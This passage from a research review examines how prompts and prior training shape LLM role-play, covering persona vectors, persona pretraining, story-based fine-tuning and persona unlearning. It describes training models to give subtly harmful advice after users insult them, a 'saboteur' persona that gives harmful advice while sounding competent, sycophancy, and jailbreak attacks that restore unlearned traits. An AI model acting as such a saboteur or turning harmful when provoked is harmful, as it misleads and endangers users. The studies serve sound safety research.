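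The effects were worth estimating again after the prompt was reworded, but when only its example answers changed, the old pattern still improved predictions in four of six models. Across prompts, the old and new gains had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because nearly all the gains were positive. When the researchers subtracted the average gain, the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

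In the result most relevant to specification density, Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full character profile and measured its effect again. In base models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. If the same is true of role-play, adding up the effects of separate facts would greatly overstate the effect of a dense prompt. This would also help explain the half-French character's wine and cheese.

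The experiment can't show why the effect shrank. The other facts may have made the trait less informative, or the trait may have had less influence simply because the text was longer. Replacing those facts with filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Some of the remaining effects were small enough to be sensitive to rounding in the models' calculations.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a model that responds more strongly to a persona is not necessarily more accurate. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more to personas was worse at predicting how real groups of Americans answered survey questions. Most of the loss came from overconfidence, and adjusting the probabilities largely removed it. But the models still got the direction of differences between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample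 agreed 95% of the time. A persuasion score would be higher for the more responsive version whether or not its answers had moved in the right direction.

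## What happens when training changes the model's prior knowledge of characters?

A model keeps everything it learned about Sherlock Holmes when his name is removed from a prompt, and that knowledge may affect its answers even if it can't identify him from the description. Comparing known characters with invented ones is also an indirect test of prior knowledge, because the two groups differ in more than fame.

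Researchers can test the effect of prior knowledge more directly by keeping the prompt the same and changing what the model has learned. They can compare stages of a model's training, add training text about a kind of character, or train the model not to behave in a certain way. Four studies from 2026 use these methods, although none set out to measure how strongly a model's prior knowledge affects role-play. They examine broad traits, such as cruelty, or types of character, rather than anyone as specific as Holmes.

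### When traits appear in pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B. At each one, the researchers extracted a steering direction for each trait, as they did with the two descriptions of Alex, and measured whether steering with it made the trait more visible in the model's writing.

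Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method needs coherent text, which the earliest checkpoints couldn't produce. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had little effect even at the end of pretraining. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus-8B, the second model the researchers tested.

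Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Later directions generally worked better. In Apertus, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model, so early directions don't always work after post-training.

The researchers conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training only changes how strongly the model expresses it. The steering results support a weaker claim, that the finished model still responds to a direction from pretraining. They don't show that the model uses this direction when a prompt describes a cruel character.

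In OLMo, the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy dropped at preference training. Jun and colleagues found that fidelity to immoral characters fell at the same stage in a larger OLMo model. The two results are consistent, although the first concerns a single trait and the second a full profile.

A model needs some representation of cruelty to play any cruel character, known or invented. The early directions therefore help explain how a description can work at all, but they explain little of what the name Voldemort adds, because a model could represent cruelty long before it has read much about him.

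Researchers could use the same checkpoints to study named characters. They could test each checkpoint with a name-only prompt for Voldemort and with a full description, and see whether the description adds less as the model learns more about him. Voldemort would serve as the unfamiliar character at early checkpoints and the familiar one at later checkpoints. Researchers would still need an invented villain as a control, because the model also gets better at using descriptions as training continues.

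### A persona written into the pretraining text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, researchers inserted comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote them, commenting on each document in the first person as someone who held the values listed in a constitution the researchers had written for the assistant. Each comment followed a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's replies. The comments increased the amount of training text by only 0.55%.

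The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third not at all. The early and late versions used the same documents and comments, so they differed mainly in when they trained on the comments. All versions were then post-trained on the same 300,000 conversations, which were written to fit the persona.

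The early version followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, its rate of risky choices was 19 percentage points lower than the late version's and 18 points lower than the ordinary version's. In smaller models trained on less text, these differences were about 4 and 2 points. Since model size and the amount of text changed together, it isn't clear which mattered.

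These figures could reflect the post-training conversations as much as the pretraining. To separate the two, the researchers chose five articles of the constitution and, for each one, repeated the post-training without the conversations that cited it. The ordinary model then never cited that article. The early version still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over the five articles, though for one of the five the rate was zero. It must have learned these citations in pretraining. But most of them disappeared when post-training no longer reinforced them, so a persona can be present in the model without showing much in its behaviour.

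The improvement on the moral dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers that suited the persona. Post-training has to connect the assistant with a persona the model already knows, which the researchers call persona binding. A persona prompt may have to make a similar connection, which would explain why GPT-4.1 showed so little of Voldemort's values when the prompt only named him, and more when it also told the model to play him.

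If early training made the persona a stronger prior, it should be harder to displace with other roles. The closest test is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers and sometimes use role-play. All the versions trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary one, but the late version did at least as well as the early one. This is some evidence that early training didn't make the prior stronger, though the published average combines eight sets of attacks, most of which don't depend on role-play.

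The models are small, and the scores for values come from the probabilities they gave to fixed options, not from what they wrote. The persona was also the assistant's own, and nobody has tested whether adding comments by an invented detective to 10% of the documents would make her as easy to evoke as Holmes.

### Bees, crows and sarcasm

The comments worked best in the first person. In the smaller model, third-person comments hardly improved adherence to the constitution. *Story Imprinting* (2026), however, found that finished models can pick up behaviour from third-person stories about people. Those stories made up a much larger share of the training, and the behaviour was simpler, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

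In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about one person helping another. In half of the stories, the helper was polite and useful. In the other half, the main character was a rival type, such as a dismissive helper. In half of the stories of each type, the other person said not to do something. The helpful character then started talking about bees, and the dismissive one about crows.

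Bees have no obvious connection with being helpful, so they can act as a marker. If a user tells the trained model not to do something and the model mentions bees, it has probably drawn on the helpful characters. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

Without a system prompt, the model used the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' animal in about 10%. The gap was smallest, at about 30% versus 20%, when the rival was a polite person asking for help. The default assistant persona therefore takes more from characters who resemble it.

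When the researchers gave the same trained model a system prompt whose full text was "You speak in a highly sarcastic, eye rolling style," it drew more on the sarcastic characters than on the helpful ones. The prompt mentions neither animal, so the behaviour must have come from training, but the prompt determined which of the two learned behaviours appeared. Among the four studies' results, this one comes closest to showing a prompt and a prior acting together.

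The nine-word sarcastic prompt had a clearer effect than a four-sentence prompt for a saboteur, who sounds like a competent expert but gives harmful advice. The saboteur prompt mostly made the helpful characters' animal less common. Because the personas differ, this comparison doesn't show that short prompts work better. A saboteur also sounds like a helpful assistant, so the model may have drawn on both characters.

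Another experiment varied how closely the persona in the system prompt matched the rival helper, who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers gave the model prompts with one, two or all three of these features. With two, the rival's animal was already more common than the helpful characters' animal, which almost disappeared with all three. The experiment did not test specification density, because every prompt specified whether to include each feature. For example, the prompt that called for sarcasm also banned lists and French. A density test would call for sarcasm and leave the other two features open. If the model then added lists and French, it would be filling in the character from its training.

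The effect also appears in a base model, without a ready-made assistant. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories, then used example dialogues to introduce Fred, an irritable man who wasn't in any of the stories. The model's portrayal of Fred drew more on the dismissive and sarcastic characters than on the helpful ones. Researchers who assume that a model has no prior for an invented character like Fred would therefore underestimate how much the prior contributes.

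Fred might resemble the dismissive characters only in tone, since his introduction and their stories probably both contain many irritable words. The stories could also differ in other ways, because changing a few words can't turn a helpful character into a dismissive one. Another experiment avoided this problem by using stories with a blank for the name of a university on a sweatshirt or a cup, which the researchers filled with either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' marker in 49.6% of conversations and the others' in 21.7%. The model can therefore favour one kind of character without a difference in emotional tone. However, this experiment didn't vary the system prompt, so tone could still have contributed to the change under the sarcastic prompt.

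A model can also learn what a type of character likes from emotional narration, without reading an explicit statement of it. In another set of stories, the helper always gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only the description of body language showed whether they enjoyed it. Kimi-K2.6 later chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after training on stories where the helper showed pleasure, and 16% after stories where the helper showed reluctance. The narration changes a fact about the character as well as the tone, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

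These results all come from fine-tuning on a concentrated set of machine-written stories, which is very different from training on a huge collection of text in which a character appears only occasionally. Transfer was much weaker when the stories used to train the base model were mixed with text more like ordinary pretraining data.

### Training a model not to play a trait

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to make a trait hard to elicit even when the system prompt describes it. They tested six models and five traits, using trait-only prompts that describe the behaviour without naming it. For each trait, they had a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and found the direction that separated its activations under the two. They then trained the model so that, just before it answered a prompt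 calling for the trait, its internal state would move away from that direction and otherwise resemble its state under the opposite instruction.

A judge rated how strongly each answer showed the trait. In the table, 100 means no visible trace of it and 0 means that it dominated every answer. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Trait | Before training | After training | After training, under repeated attack |
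|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 91.5 |

The training worked well for most models, but less well for sycophancy in Gemma-4-31B, which scored 52.8. Llama's evil persona was already weak before training, which fits the evidence that chat models struggle to play immoral characters.

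In the attack, another model wrote five framings for each question, adjusting them in response to earlier answers, and only the most successful one counted toward the score. Choosing the strongest of five answers would lower the score somewhat even if the framings had no particular effect. But sycophancy and hallucination returned much more than the other traits, so at least some of the ability to express them probably remained.

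Li and colleagues' scores measure only whether the model shows a trait, so a model could score 100 because it no longer knows how to be rude or because it has learned not to be. They aim to remove a way of responding and accept that the model may still be able to describe it. Asking the model to identify the rude reply in a pair, or to explain why a remark is insulting, would help distinguish the two cases.

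An older unlearning method produced the opposite pattern. After training with it, Llama reproduced much less of its earlier rude answers, but it was still rude in other ways, and its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. Likewise, a model trained to unlearn text about a character might still be able to improvise the character from general traits.

The model could also have become worse at following persona instructions in general. After training against impoliteness, Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell by 10.5 percentage points. It remained almost as respectful when told to be, but chat models are usually respectful without being told. This explanation remains possible because none of the main scores covers an unrelated role, such as a pirate.

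Li and colleagues didn't vary the length or detail of the descriptions, so we don't know how much of a trait a more detailed prompt could restore. New instructions paired with new questions restored little, with scores between 95 and 100 for all five traits. If the training acts like a fixed subtraction from the trait's log-odds, a strong enough description could still overcome it. If the training removes the trait altogether, describing a character as a flatterer should have no effect, however many examples of her flattery the prompt includes. A rule to call every plan brilliant might still work, because the model could follow it without a concept of a flatterer. Comparing a detailed character description with a list of such rules would help distinguish the two possibilities.

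### How directly the studies test the prior

The studies differ in what they changed and in whether they also varied the prompt:

| What changed in training | What varied in the prompt | What the test concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of pretraining completed | Nothing relevant to density | Four broad traits |
| Comments by a designed persona, added early, late or never | Nothing relevant to density | The assistant's values |
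| Stories about rival types of character | The requested persona | Types of character |
| Training against a trait | Wording of the request | Five broad traits |

The story experiment is the most useful for understanding role-play because the researchers chose both what the model learned and which persona it played. But each type of character appeared in 4,000 stories, so the model's prior knowledge of the two types should have been about equally strong.

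A different experiment in *Story Imprinting* did vary the amount of training. Its characters gave good advice until somebody insulted them, and then gave subtly harmful advice. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 6,000 stories and changed how many of them showed this behaviour. When a user was rude, the trained model gave harmful advice in these proportions of conversations:

| Stories showing the behaviour | Harmful advice | Log-odds |
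|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | −2.9 |
| 100 | 18.6% | −1.5 |
| 2,000 | 59.9% | 0.4 |

The first 100 stories raised the log-odds by about 1.5, and the next 1,900 raised them by only 1.9. This resembles the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues found for examples in a prompt. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the harmful advice at the start seemed to come from giving in to an annoyed user. Still, it suggests that researchers could control the strength of a prior through the number of stories, and that the first few would matter most.

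Researchers could use an invented detective to test whether prior knowledge makes a description less useful. They would train one copy of a model on 2,000 stories about her, another on 100, and a third on none. Each copy would then play her from a prompt giving only her name and from a detailed description. If the hypothesis is right, the description should add least in the copy trained on the most stories. Repeating the test with a second detective, with the numbers of stories reversed across the copies, would show whether the result depends on the character.

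The copy of the model that isn't trained on anything about the detective should still be trained on an equal number of stories about other people. Otherwise, a side effect of fine-tuning could look like an effect of knowing about the detective. Even stories meant to be neutral about spreadsheets raised Kimi-K2.6's preference for spreadsheets from 36% to 43%, and they substantially lowered GPT-4.1's.

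It would be harder to do the reverse and remove a model's knowledge of Holmes. Researchers have developed methods for removing knowledge of books and real people, and they could compare the altered model with the original on identical prompts. But the training might also damage the model's knowledge of detectives or Victorian London, which it would also need to play an invented detective. Researchers would have to check that it could still play a different Victorian detective as well as before.
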